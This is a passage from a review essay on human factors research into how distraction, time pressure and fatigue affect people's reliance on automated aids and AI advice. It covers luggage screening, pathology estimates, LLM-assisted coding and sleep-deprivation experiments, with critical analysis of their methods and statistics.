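| Counting a sound in songs | 64.6% → 71.7% | 69.6% → 70.2% |
| Counting a word in text | 57.8% → 64.8% | 65.9% → 67.8% |
| Counting a symbol in text | 65.9% → 68.2% | 68.9% → 68.6% |

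Averaged over the four tasks, agreement rose by about 3 points when the aid reported a knife and hardly changed when it reported none. Phillips and Madhavan argue that the type of distraction matters, because tasks interfere more when they use the same sense or the same kind of information. But the differences between types of distraction fell just short of statistical significance (p = .054 and p = .062) and did not follow the pattern they had predicted, so I would not base a workplace design on them.

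The figures also combine agreement with right and wrong advice, so they measure reliance rather than overreliance. This matters because only a fifth of the bags contained a knife. If the aid was equally accurate on bags with and without knives, it reported a knife in 76 of every 200 bags and was wrong about 48 of them. Students who became more willing to accept these reports would mostly have been accepting false alarms. Each image disappeared after three seconds and the aid's message came at the end of the trial, so students could not check the advice against the image even without a second task. The second task therefore could not have reduced checking, though it could have made students less sure of what they had seen.

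Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, varied both task load and trust in a simulated command centre. The simulation involved information warfare, in which an enemy may have tampered with what the system shows. People who trusted the automation more also used it more, and the results suggested that a high task load weakened this link. The weaker link does not by itself show more overreliance, because it could mean either that busy people kept using a system they had come to distrust or that they made less use of one they trusted.

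There is good evidence that people monitoring an aid miss more of its failures when they have other tasks to do, although their instructions and how constant the aid's performance is also matter. Whether other tasks also make people miss bad advice is still an open question. The prescribing experiment measured the relevant errors but never made students do two things at once. People in the luggage experiment did have a second task, but the experiment did not separate good advice from bad. A better test would give people a continuous second task while they judge advice that is sometimes wrong, let them check that advice, and include a group that makes the same decisions without any advice.

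## Do short deadlines make people follow an aid when searching for targets?

Stephen Rice and colleagues found that people searching for a target follow an aid more often under a short deadline, which improves their performance if the aid is good. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey ran similar experiments about a decade later and never found that a deadline improved overall performance. Both groups used search tasks much like Phillips and Madhavan's luggage screening, in which an aid reports whether an image contains a target.

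### Hurried people and a good aid

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked participants to detect targets in a simulated drone mission with a diagnostic aid. They varied the aid's reliability and the time available. Participants under time pressure depended on the aid more than those who had longer to evaluate its recommendations. This extra dependence improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable, but time pressure made performance worse when the aid was unreliable.

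Having less time can help because people with plenty of time overrule a good aid too often. Tunstall and Rice (2013), in *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, describe an earlier experiment by Rice and David Keller in which unhurried people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people tended to comply, and they matched or beat the aid. People often underuse good aids even without a deadline. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people looking for knives in X-rays with a 93% reliable aid also used it less well than they could have.

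People can keep following an aid after the time pressure ends. Rice, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *Retention of a Time Pressure Heuristic in a Target Identification Task*, gave 72 students a 95% reliable aid and two sessions of target detection. Some students worked under time pressure in both sessions, some in neither, and some in only the first or only the second. Those who started under time pressure did just as well in the second session whether or not they had to hurry again, and they kept complying with the aid even when they had time to overrule it. A shortage of time can't explain this, so the first session had probably taught them that following the aid worked well. That habit is useful if the aid stays 95% reliable, but people who have stopped searching would be slow to notice if it got worse.

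### Why following more often can help or hurt

Suppose that a person working alone is right on 80% of images with ample time and on 65% when hurried. A fall of some kind is realistic, since research on visual search consistently finds that people under time pressure trade accuracy for speed, according to *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (2026). Suppose also that the person copies the aid's answer on some images and searches the rest without its help. If the aid and the person are each as accurate on the copied images as on the others, then

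accuracy = share copied × aid's accuracy + share searched × person's own accuracy.

With ample time, the person copies the aid on 40% of images. If the aid is 95% accurate, their overall accuracy is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%. The table shows what happens under a deadline if they keep copying at the same rate, and if they copy twice as often.

| | 95% accurate aid | 60% accurate aid |
|---|---|---|
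| Ample time, copies 40% | 86% | 72% |
| Hurried, copies 40% | 77% | 63% |
| Hurried, copies 80% | 89% | 61% |

Copying more often raises a hurried person's accuracy by 12 percentage points with the good aid and lowers it by 2 with the poor one. Each time they copy the aid instead of searching, their chance of being right changes from 65% to 95% with the good aid, or to 60% with the poor one. Copying an aid exactly as accurate as the hurried person would not change their accuracy.

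The deadline itself causes most of the loss with the poor aid. Accuracy falls 11 points, from 72% to 61%, and the person would have lost 9 of those points even if they had copied the aid no more than before. So when hurried people do badly with an unreliable aid, as in Rice and colleagues' experiment, only the test for moderation described earlier can show whether following the aid was the cause.

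With the good aid, accuracy under the deadline exceeds the unhurried 86% only if the person copies the aid on more than 70% of images. If they went from copying 40% to copying 55%, their accuracy would be 81.5%, so they would be following the aid more but doing worse than before the deadline. Reliance may therefore have changed even if an experiment finds no overall benefit from time pressure.

A person can also make fewer errors overall while overrelying more on the aid. The good aid is wrong on 5 images in 100, and the person copies 2 of those errors with ample time but 4 when hurried and copying 80% of the aid's answers. If the copied errors are missed weapons, an airport might prefer the slower screener, even though that screener makes more errors overall.

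Tunstall and Rice varied the difficulty of the search as well as the time, and found that the deadline helped less when targets were easy to find. This fits the same arithmetic, because people who can spot the target even in a hurry gain less from copying the aid.

### Deadlines that brought no benefit

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) report two luggage-screening experiments. Participants inspected X-rays without an aid, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one. Everyone had 4.5 seconds per image in one condition and 9 in the other.

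In the first experiment, participants saw the aid's advice before they inspected the image, and the shorter time limit reduced performance both with and without an aid. In the second, they inspected the image first, then saw the advice and made a final decision. The shorter limit then reduced performance only among people without an aid, and even the less reliable aid prevented this drop. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

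The second experiment is compatible with people relying more on the aid under time pressure. If a deadline makes people worse at searching but their aided performance holds steady, the aid is probably contributing more to their answers. In this experiment, it didn't contribute enough to produce a net gain.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, also measured how much of each image people searched. Each X-ray turned grey after a fifth of a second, and participants moved a small window over it with the mouse to see what was underneath. Twenty-one participants had 5 seconds per image and 24 had 10. Each screened 120 images alone and 120 with an 85% accurate aid, which gave its advice before the image appeared.

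Participants who had 5 seconds were right on 83.7% of images, compared with 90.4% for those who had 10. The deadline did not significantly change the aid's effect on any measure. When a bag contained no weapon, people with the aid stopped searching sooner than people without it, but the shorter deadline did not increase this difference.

Hurried participants used the weapons' usual location as a shortcut, rather than the aid. In each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. With 5 seconds, people were 4.8 points more accurate when the weapon was in that quarter than when it was elsewhere. With 10 seconds, the location made no difference.

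This experiment could hardly have reproduced the benefit that Rice's group reported. Hurried participants were right on 83.7% of images, averaged over those with and without the aid. Copying the 85% accurate aid every time would have raised their accuracy by only about one percentage point, and would have lowered unhurried participants' accuracy by about five. Rieger and colleagues similarly argue that it was sensible not to depend much on this aid. They add that the earlier studies used much stronger time pressure, which might have forced participants to depend on the aid.

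The scoring may also have hidden some reliance on the aid. When participants ran out of time, the experimenters recorded "no target", so someone who meant to accept the aid's warning but pressed the key too late would have appeared to reject it. This would happen more often with 5 seconds than with 10. The two groups also had only 21 and 24 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate change in reliance.

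Rieger and Manzey, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, later tested a highly reliable aid. Participants searched simulated medical images for target letters. The time limit changed from image to image in one experiment and between blocks of images in the other. In both, the shorter limit made unaided people worse at telling images with targets from images without them, but did not make aided people worse. Participants searched less when hurried and less when aided. Rieger and Manzey interpret this as participants following the aid without thoroughly checking it. Even so, people with the aid always did worse than the aid alone.

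Both groups have found that a good aid can offset the harm that time pressure does to performance. They disagree about whether people under time pressure then do better than people without it, and whether they can perform as well as the aid.

### Advice before or after the search

Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments suggest that a deadline does less harm when people search the bag before they see the aid's advice. People who see the advice first may search only enough to confirm it, and a short deadline reduces even that search. Searching first makes them form their own view, and they know how much of the bag they inspected. If the aid then disagrees, they can accept its answer if they were unsure and keep their own if they were confident.

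The deadline also applies to a different part of the work. When advice comes after the inspection, considering it takes no time away from the search. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) notes that studies of AI advice suggest limiting the time to look has different effects from limiting the time to decide.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair was of the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and answered again, with no time limit on their responses. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

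| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice | Gain | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

The figures for accuracy before advice are calculated from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. Advice helped significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10, and participants also changed their answers more often. Hua and colleagues call this greater reliance, but they point out that hurried participants were wrong more often before advice, so they had more occasions to change their answers.

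That accounts for most of the increase, by a rough calculation. Participants' first answers would have differed from the system's on about 36% to 39% of the 2-second pairs and 32% to 35% of the 10-second pairs, depending on how accurate participants were where the system was wrong. Almost all the changes were towards the system's answer, so participants switched to it in a little under half of these disagreements at either time limit. The shorter deadline mainly made them disagree with the system more often, and had little effect on how readily they switched when they disagreed.

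It is less clear whether the deadline increased overreliance. When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44% at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. This pattern suggests more overreliance under pressure, but it was not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two of the system's errors at each time limit. An earlier version that Hua and colleagues ran with an easier set of faces showed the pattern they expected, but again the effect was not significant.

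The order of advice can't explain all the results. In the medical-image study, having the aid reduced how much people searched, so they probably had its advice while they searched. Even so, a good aid protected hurried people. Rieger and Manzey also changed the order between their two luggage experiments rather than within one, so other differences between the participants could have contributed.

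### Planning and choosing under a deadline

In search experiments, the aid usually gives its answer without being asked. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, studied a task in which people got the aid's answer only if they asked for it. Sixteen people, mostly students, assigned missiles to missions, either by hand or by asking the computer for a plan. The computer's plans always obeyed the fixed rules but were usually not the best possible.

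Each participant planned two strikes, with five minutes for each. In the hurried scenario, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, which left 90 seconds to make a new plan. The odds of participants making more requests for a computer plan were twice as high in that scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). But neither the sequences of actions they used to solve the problem nor their overall performance changed significantly.

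This is weak evidence that time pressure increases reliance. The new orders gave participants a second problem to solve, so they had a reason to request a second plan regardless of how much time was left. A fairer test would reverse the priorities in both scenarios and allow more time in one of them.

Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation after the new orders, but were under too much pressure to think clearly. A deadline can therefore also reduce reliance on an aid if using it means switching to an unfamiliar method. The best result in the hurried scenario came from someone who trusted the computer, accepted its plan as good enough and changed one pair of assignments.

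Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants were less accurate in deciding when to accept the advice when they had 12 seconds. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that the participants with 12 seconds also detected fewer of the aid's errors. Making the automation more transparent improved accuracy but did not remove the effect of the deadline. This fits the limited attention account, because extra information about the advice doesn't help people much if they don't have time to read it.

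Hurried people might also follow an aid because they are anxious rather than because they lack time. McGuire and Bernkopf (2023), in *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, tested the effect of stress on 80 people, nearly all of them on active military duty. Some took a standard stress test, which raised their anxiety and levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and the others took a milder version. They then predicted the next number in a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one 90% reliable and the other 60%. Overall, stress did not significantly change how often they switched to a partner's answer. The study had fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that stress alone explains Rice's results.

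### Which differences explain the conflict?

The two groups' results most likely differ because their aids outperformed a hurried person by different amounts. Rice's group combined strong time pressure with highly reliable aids, and found that the aids helped more when targets were hard to find. In those conditions, people have much to gain by copying the aid and little time to do anything else. Rieger and colleagues' 2021 study combined a milder deadline with a less reliable aid and a fairly easy task, so copying the aid offered almost no benefit. The highly reliable aid in the medical-image study offset the harm from the deadline.

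The studies differed in the strength of the deadline, the reliability of the aid and the difficulty of the task, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor matters. A direct test would combine several time limits, from comfortable to nearly impossible, with aids that are more and less accurate than a hurried person. It would also measure how often people follow wrong advice. The order of advice plausibly explains why Rieger and Manzey's two luggage experiments differed, but it explains the disagreement between the groups less well.

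None of these differences fully explains Rice and Keller's finding that hurried people could outperform the aid. Someone who copies every answer can only match it. To do better, people have to overrule the aid mainly when it is wrong, and hurried people have less time to recognise those cases. In Hua and colleagues' experiment and in the medical-image study, people with an aid did worse than the aid alone at every time limit.

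## Does limited time increase reliance on AI advice?

People who are short of time often rely more on AI advice, especially if they see it before they have formed their own view. It is much less clear that they make more errors as a result, because good advice also prevents some of the errors that hurry causes. If time is short only after the advice arrives, people may even rely on it less.

Relying more on AI advice can mean relying on it more often or more heavily. Suppose a pathologist thinks that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and an AI puts the figure at 40%. The pathologist might accept the AI's figure in more cases than before, or might move further towards it in each case, say to 35% instead of 25%. Neither is an error in itself. Moving to 35% instead of 25% brings the pathologist closer to the truth if the true figure is 38%, but further from it if the true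 figure is 18%.

### Pathologists with a ten-second countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured reliance and errors separately in 28 people who work in pathology, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Hospitals need this figure because a genetic test on a tumour works only if the sample contains enough tumour DNA. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the test may miss a mutation and doctors may choose the wrong treatment.

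Each expert made estimates for 20 images alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's estimates for the same images on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system, very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA sequencing requires. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been correct without the AI followed it to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong without the AI followed it to the right side. Of the 38 harmful changes, 19 were made under the countdown and 19 without it, so there is no sign that time pressure made them more frequent. But with so few cases, the data are also compatible with a rise or fall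 of about four percentage points.

The 7% understates how readily the experts followed wrong advice, because the 560 estimates include those in which the AI was right. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 26% two weeks later without any advice. Everyone had the AI in the second round, so there was no group working alone both times to show how often this happens. Without such a group, practice may also explain part of the improvement with the AI. The comparison between hurried and unhurried estimates is more reliable, because each expert made both kinds in each round and Rosbach and colleagues randomised which came first.

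| Average distance from the true percentage | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 points | 15.29 points |
| With the AI | 11.74 points | 12.23 points |
| With the AI, where it overturned a correct judgement | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |

The countdown worsened unaided estimates by 1.7 points and aided ones by 0.5, but the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The overturned judgements were 8.4 points further from the truth with the countdown than without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more frequent. The evidence for greater severity is thin, because there were 19 cases in each condition and the errors varied widely. The margin of uncertainty is about 12 points either way, by a rough calculation.

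The larger errors in those 19 cases are still enough to account for all of the half-point that the countdown added to the average aided estimate. The other 261 hurried estimates were about as accurate as their unhurried counterparts.

### How heavily did the experts rely on the AI?

To measure this, Rosbach and colleagues compared how far each expert moved from their first estimate with how far they remained from the AI's figure:

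weight on advice = distance moved ÷ (distance moved + distance remaining).

If an expert first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the expert's final answer is 30%, the expert has moved 10 points toward the AI's figure and remains 10 points away from it. The weight is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. It is 0 if the expert keeps their first estimate and 1 if they adopt the AI's figure.

Experts relied slightly more on the AI when hurried. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017), which in the example gives final answers of 29.6% and 30.8%. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), a shorter report on the experiment, gives the weight in the overturned cases as 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. Heavier reliance could therefore explain why those errors were larger,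 although this comparison is also limited by the small number of cases.

The measure also ignores the direction in which people move, which could exaggerate the effect of the countdown. An expert who goes from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's 40%, still scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. An expert who ignores the AI but happens to go from 20% to 25% also scores 0.25. If hurried estimates are less consistent from one occasion to the next, the average weight would rise even if nobody paid more attention to the AI.

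Rosbach and colleagues also ran a second analysis that avoids the problem with direction, predicting each final answer from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But inconsistent first estimates would also predict final answers less well, so this analysis does not rule out inconsistency as the explanation. Testing a group that made hurried estimates twice without the AI would distinguish between the two explanations.

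*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024) found that the same experts relied on the AI more when it agreed with their mistakes. This tendency was weaker under the countdown, even though overall reliance was higher. One possible reason is that hurried experts gave the AI more weight whether or not it supported their first view.

### Advice first or second

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues compared people who saw AI advice before answering with people who answered first and could then change their minds. Participants solved logic puzzles in which they used a list of rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. Medicines that were acceptable but not the best earned half marks. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one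 20% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance if it matched the AI's recommendation but was not the best medicine.

In the larger of the two experiments, 316 people worked on the puzzles for 20 minutes. Some saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. They could take longer, but the puzzle timer turned red.

| | Average score: no timers → timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
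|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Advice after a first answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

The timers raised overreliance significantly, by 18 percentage points, when the advice came first. The increase was smaller when people answered before seeing the advice, and Swaroop and colleagues describe it as marginal. Answering first gave some protection, but people who did so took longer over each puzzle when hurried.

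Part of the 18-point rise may be coincidence, because a hurried person might settle for the first acceptable medicine they find, and sometimes the AI will have recommended the same one. Even without advice, people chose worse medicines when hurried, and their average score fell by 15 points. To separate coincidence from reliance, one would need to know how often people without advice chose the medicine that the AI would have recommended.

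The other experiment, with 159 people, found no significant increase in overreliance when the advice came first (51% without timers and 56% with them, p = 0.13). Each participant alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. People who had worked with a timer kept working fast after it disappeared, much as Rice's students kept complying with their aid after the time pressure ended. Alternating the shifts therefore probably hid some of the effect, so the larger experiment is the better test.

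### Short of time before or after the advice

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people had to study a problem and how long they had to consider the AI's advice. Participants always answered alone before seeing the advice. The effect of having less time to study the problem depended on the task, but people followed the AI less when they had less time to consider its advice.

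Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, contrast this result with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people saw an AI's prediction of a student's performance at the start and moved further from wrong predictions when they had more time. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that both results may reflect anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one has and adjust it too little. A deadline would leave people less time to adjust, so they would stay close to the AI's answer if they saw it first, or to their own if they had already given one.

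Anchoring fits several of the other results. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate alongside the image, two weeks after making their own, and the countdown moved their estimates slightly closer to the AI's. Swaroop's participants overrelied much more under time pressure when the advice came first. In the face-matching experiment, Hua and colleagues limited only the time before the advice, and participants were about equally ready to switch when the system disagreed with them, regardless of the time limit.

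This explanation fits Swaroop's other group less well, because people who answered first also overrelied slightly more when hurried. But the timers hurried them at both stages, with a recommended 60 seconds for the first answer and 20 seconds to reconsider it. Less time for the first answer could make people less sure of it and more willing to switch, while less time to reconsider could make them keep it. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

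A simpler explanation for Cao's result is that people who have only a few seconds after the advice arrives may not have time to read and consider it, so they keep their original answer. If so, a short deadline should reduce reliance more when the advice comes with a long explanation than when it is a single number. Anchoring alone gives no reason to expect that difference.

### Handing work to a language model

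Someone using a chatbot or coding assistant can hand over any part of a job, not just accept or reject an answer. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) asked 40 experienced freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. The researchers recorded what the developers did and used a language model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken without AI. The offloading score is the share of those estimated steps that the AI saved. Someone who took 100 steps but would have needed 160 without AI scores (160 − 100) ÷ 160 = 0.375.

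Developers with one hour averaged a score of 0.451, compared with 0.308 for those with four hours (p = 0.018). They also used the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group, and rejected it less often (15.6% compared with 22.8%). So they relied on the AI for more of the work and seem to have examined its output less.

Padmakumar and colleagues did not measure errors in the code, so the experiment cannot show that the shorter deadline increased overreliance. Even without overreliance, a developer with a quarter of the time has a good reason to delegate more. The researchers did use ten questions to test how well developers understood their own programs. Developers who had delegated more tended to answer slightly worse, but the correlation was very weak (−0.145). It strengthened to −0.44 when the researchers left out the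 roughly 30% of developers who had delegated a lot and still understood their programs well. Since the researchers identified that group only after seeing the results, the stronger figure needs confirmation.

The experiment is also weaker evidence about deadlines than its main result suggests. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance, so they treated a higher score in the one-hour group as evidence that their measure was valid. Other measures, such as the number of interactions with the AI and the share of time spent using it, did not differ significantly between the groups.

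Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, looked at the quality of the work instead. Their participants wrote an argumentative essay based on a set of documents, which took about 20 minutes in pilot tests. According to Claire Fu's article for the University of Chicago, some participants had 10 minutes and others had 30. They could use a language model throughout, only in the first third of the session, only in the last third, or not at all.

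People who had the model from the start wrote better essays than people who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but tended to write worse ones when they had 30. Fu describes this as a reversal, but Zhi and colleagues report the 30-minute result only as a trend. Using the model early therefore seems to help people who have too little time to think the question through, and may hurt those who have enough.

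Zhi and colleagues also compared the arguments in the essays with those the model had offered. According to Fu, people who began alone produced many more arguments of their own when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, while people who had the model from the start produced hardly any more. Extra time may therefore do little to restore independent thinking if people already have the AI's answer.

### Does more reliance mean more errors?

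Swaroop's results show how overreliance can rise sharply while performance hardly changes. The AI recommended an inferior answer in 40% of the puzzles. Where the advice came first, the 18-point rise in overreliance therefore means that people gave the AI's inferior answer on about 7 more puzzles in every 100. If half of those answers were wrong and half were acceptable, and if people would otherwise have found the best medicine, the average score would have fallen by about 5 points, compared with the actual fall of 3.

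Without advice, the timers lowered the score by 15 points. An employer who took the AI away from hurried workers to curb the rise in overreliance would have lowered their average score from 74% to 51%. Showing the advice after workers gave a first answer would have been better, since it reduced overreliance without lowering the score, although each puzzle took 14 seconds longer.

Experts can also benefit from imperfect advice when time is limited. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 medical providers 12 simulated cases of injured patients and a limited time to decide whether each patient needed a life-saving intervention, such as a blood transfusion. The providers were more likely to decide correctly when an AI summarized the patient's information and made a recommendation than when they had no AI, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. A summary alone did not significantly improve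 their decisions. The recommendation appeared at the end of the case, when many providers had already made an initial decision, so they often used it as a check. Because every decision had a time limit, the experiment cannot show whether the limit changed how much they relied on the AI.

Time pressure might also lead to errors by weakening people's sense of responsibility. Salatino and colleagues asked 36 military cadets and officers to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with and without AI advice. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility for their decisions at 73.3 on average when they had 15 seconds and 70.8 when they had 4, which is a small drop. Having the AI lowered the average rating from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that it can lead to overreliance, but they report no effect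 of either the deadline or the AI on how often participants attacked, and do not report how often participants followed wrong advice.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of wrong advice directly by letting people consult a chatbot that answered some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Their second experiment also varied time pressure. Correct answers offset some of the harm from time pressure, while wrong answers lowered accuracy whether or not people were hurried. Time pressure may still have made the harm from wrong answers somewhat larger or smaller.

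People may already have been following the chatbot so often that their reliance had little room to rise. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, which did not vary time pressure, people who opened the chat followed about 80% of its wrong answers. Participants were right on about 46% of questions without the chatbot, 71% when it gave correct answers and 31% when it gave wrong ones. If those rates stayed the same however often the chatbot was wrong, it would improve overall accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 62% of the time.

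People could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and they did so on more than half of the questions. A deadline could therefore increase overreliance by making them consult it more often, even if they were no more likely to believe its advice. That effect would not appear in an experiment that shows everyone the advice automatically.

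## Does fatigue make people check less?

In the most direct experiment, students who had been awake for more than 20 hours checked an aid's diagnoses slightly more thoroughly than rested students did, and fewer of them followed a wrong one. This result is much less certain to hold for other kinds of fatigue. People can be tired from losing sleep, being awake when they would normally be asleep, doing the same task for a long time, or working a long shift. A nurse at 5 a.m. near the end of a twelve-hour shift may be tired for all of these reasons, but evidence about one doesn't show how the others affect checking.

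### One night without sleep

Juliane Reichenbach, Linda Onnasch and Dietrich Manzey published the experiment in 2011. They trained 32 engineering students for four hours on AutoCAMS, the simulated life-support system, and all of them passed a skills test afterwards. Each student worked two sessions a week apart, one from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. and one from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. Before the night session, they had been up since 8 a.m. the previous day, which the experimenters confirmed with a movement sensor. Half of the students had the day session first.

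Each session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each block. Students worked without an aid in the first and last blocks. In the middle three, the aid diagnosed each fault, and for half of the students it also carried out the repair once they agreed. The experimenters told students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid was right every time until the end of the fourth block of the second session, when it gave one wrong diagnosis. Sixteen students faced this failure by day and the other 16 at night.

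| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepiness, from 1 (wide awake) to 7 (almost asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Needed readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time from alarm to first repair order | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Reichenbach and colleagues had expected students to check less at night, because Robert Hockey and two colleagues had found in 1998 that sleep-deprived people gathered less information while monitoring a simulated system. The share of readings opened is better evidence that checking increased than the time to the first repair order, which would also rise if tired students worked more slowly.

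Incomplete checks probably caused most of the errors. The seven students who followed the wrong diagnosis during the day had opened an average of 61.5% of the readings they needed for that fault, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them.

The extra care seemed to slow students on a minor task, confirming the communication link. By day, they did this faster when they had the aid. At night, their responses grew slower as the session went on, even with the aid, and they rated the work as more of an effort. This roughly fits effort regulation, which predicts that people will keep checking at the expense of a minor task, although students were no worse at recording carbon dioxide levels at night.

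Students with the more automated version of the aid found faults as quickly at night as by day while they had it, but they were slower at night in the last block, when they had to work by hand again. Students with the simpler version showed no such difference in that block. The statistical evidence for this contrast is borderline (p = 0.05), but it is a reason for caution about relying on a highly automated aid at night if it might fail completely.

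### How much can one wrong diagnosis show?

Each student faced only one wrong diagnosis, so the comparison of errors depends on 32 decisions. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.04. If one more student had followed the wrong diagnosis at night, the p-value would have been about 0.11. The experiment is good evidence that a night without sleep did not make these students much more likely to follow wrong advice, but weaker evidence that it made them less likely to.

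Alternatively, sleep loss may have kept students from becoming complacent as they usually would, rather than making them more careful than they were at the start. The 32 students opened an average of 92% of the needed readings by day. By a rough calculation, the 16 who faced the failure by day opened about 87% in that session, so the 16 who had their day session first must have opened about 97%, the same as the average at night. Rested students who were new to the aid therefore checked as carefully as tired ones. The students who checked less were also rested, but they had already worked a whole session with an aid that made no mistakes. With groups this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

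The students had plenty of time to check, since a fault occurred about once every seven minutes and took around 20 seconds to diagnose. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that students may have checked more partly to keep themselves awake, which would make sense only when there is little else to do. The warning to check diagnoses also made clear that checking was part of the main task. A tired person with a queue of other work and no such warning might behave differently.

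One sleepless night is also a poor test of how weeks of short sleep affect people. To compensate for being tired, people have to realise that their work is suffering, and *Awareness of errors is reduced by sleep loss* (2024) concludes that people who are chronically short of sleep are at risk of noticing fewer of their own errors. *Sleep restriction alters the integration of multiple information* compared restricted sleep with total sleep deprivation in a task that required people to combine past experience with new evidence. In the first of its two experiments, people made less use of both after restricted sleep, but total deprivation caused no significant change. Neither paper is about automated aids, but both suggest that someone who sleeps five hours a night for a month could have problems that Reichenbach's students did not.

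### Five in the morning

Reichenbach's night session combined sleep loss with an hour when people are normally asleep. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of time of day in a NASA-funded study, *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. Forty-nine people used AutoCAMS at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., and nobody had to stay up all night. The 5 a.m. group probably still slept less than usual, so the study did not fully separate time of day from sleep loss.

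The early group looked at the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often before faults occurred than the afternoon group did. When the aid gave its first wrong diagnosis, the early group also took more steps to check it than they had for an earlier, correct one, while the afternoon group took no more than before. This difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but it was in the same direction as Reichenbach's result.

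But the extra checking did not lead to better decisions. After the wrong diagnosis, only 17% of the repairs people ordered were correct, on average, and the time of day made no significant difference. When a later fault came with no diagnosis, 66% were correct. The early group's greater engagement helped only in terms of how many steps they took, although Clegg and colleagues write that it helped them with the diagnosis.

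Training could explain why checking helped Reichenbach's students but not Clegg's participants. They learned AutoCAMS from a 30- to 40-minute slide presentation, followed by five minutes of practice. Many of them may have opened the right readings without knowing what the readings meant.

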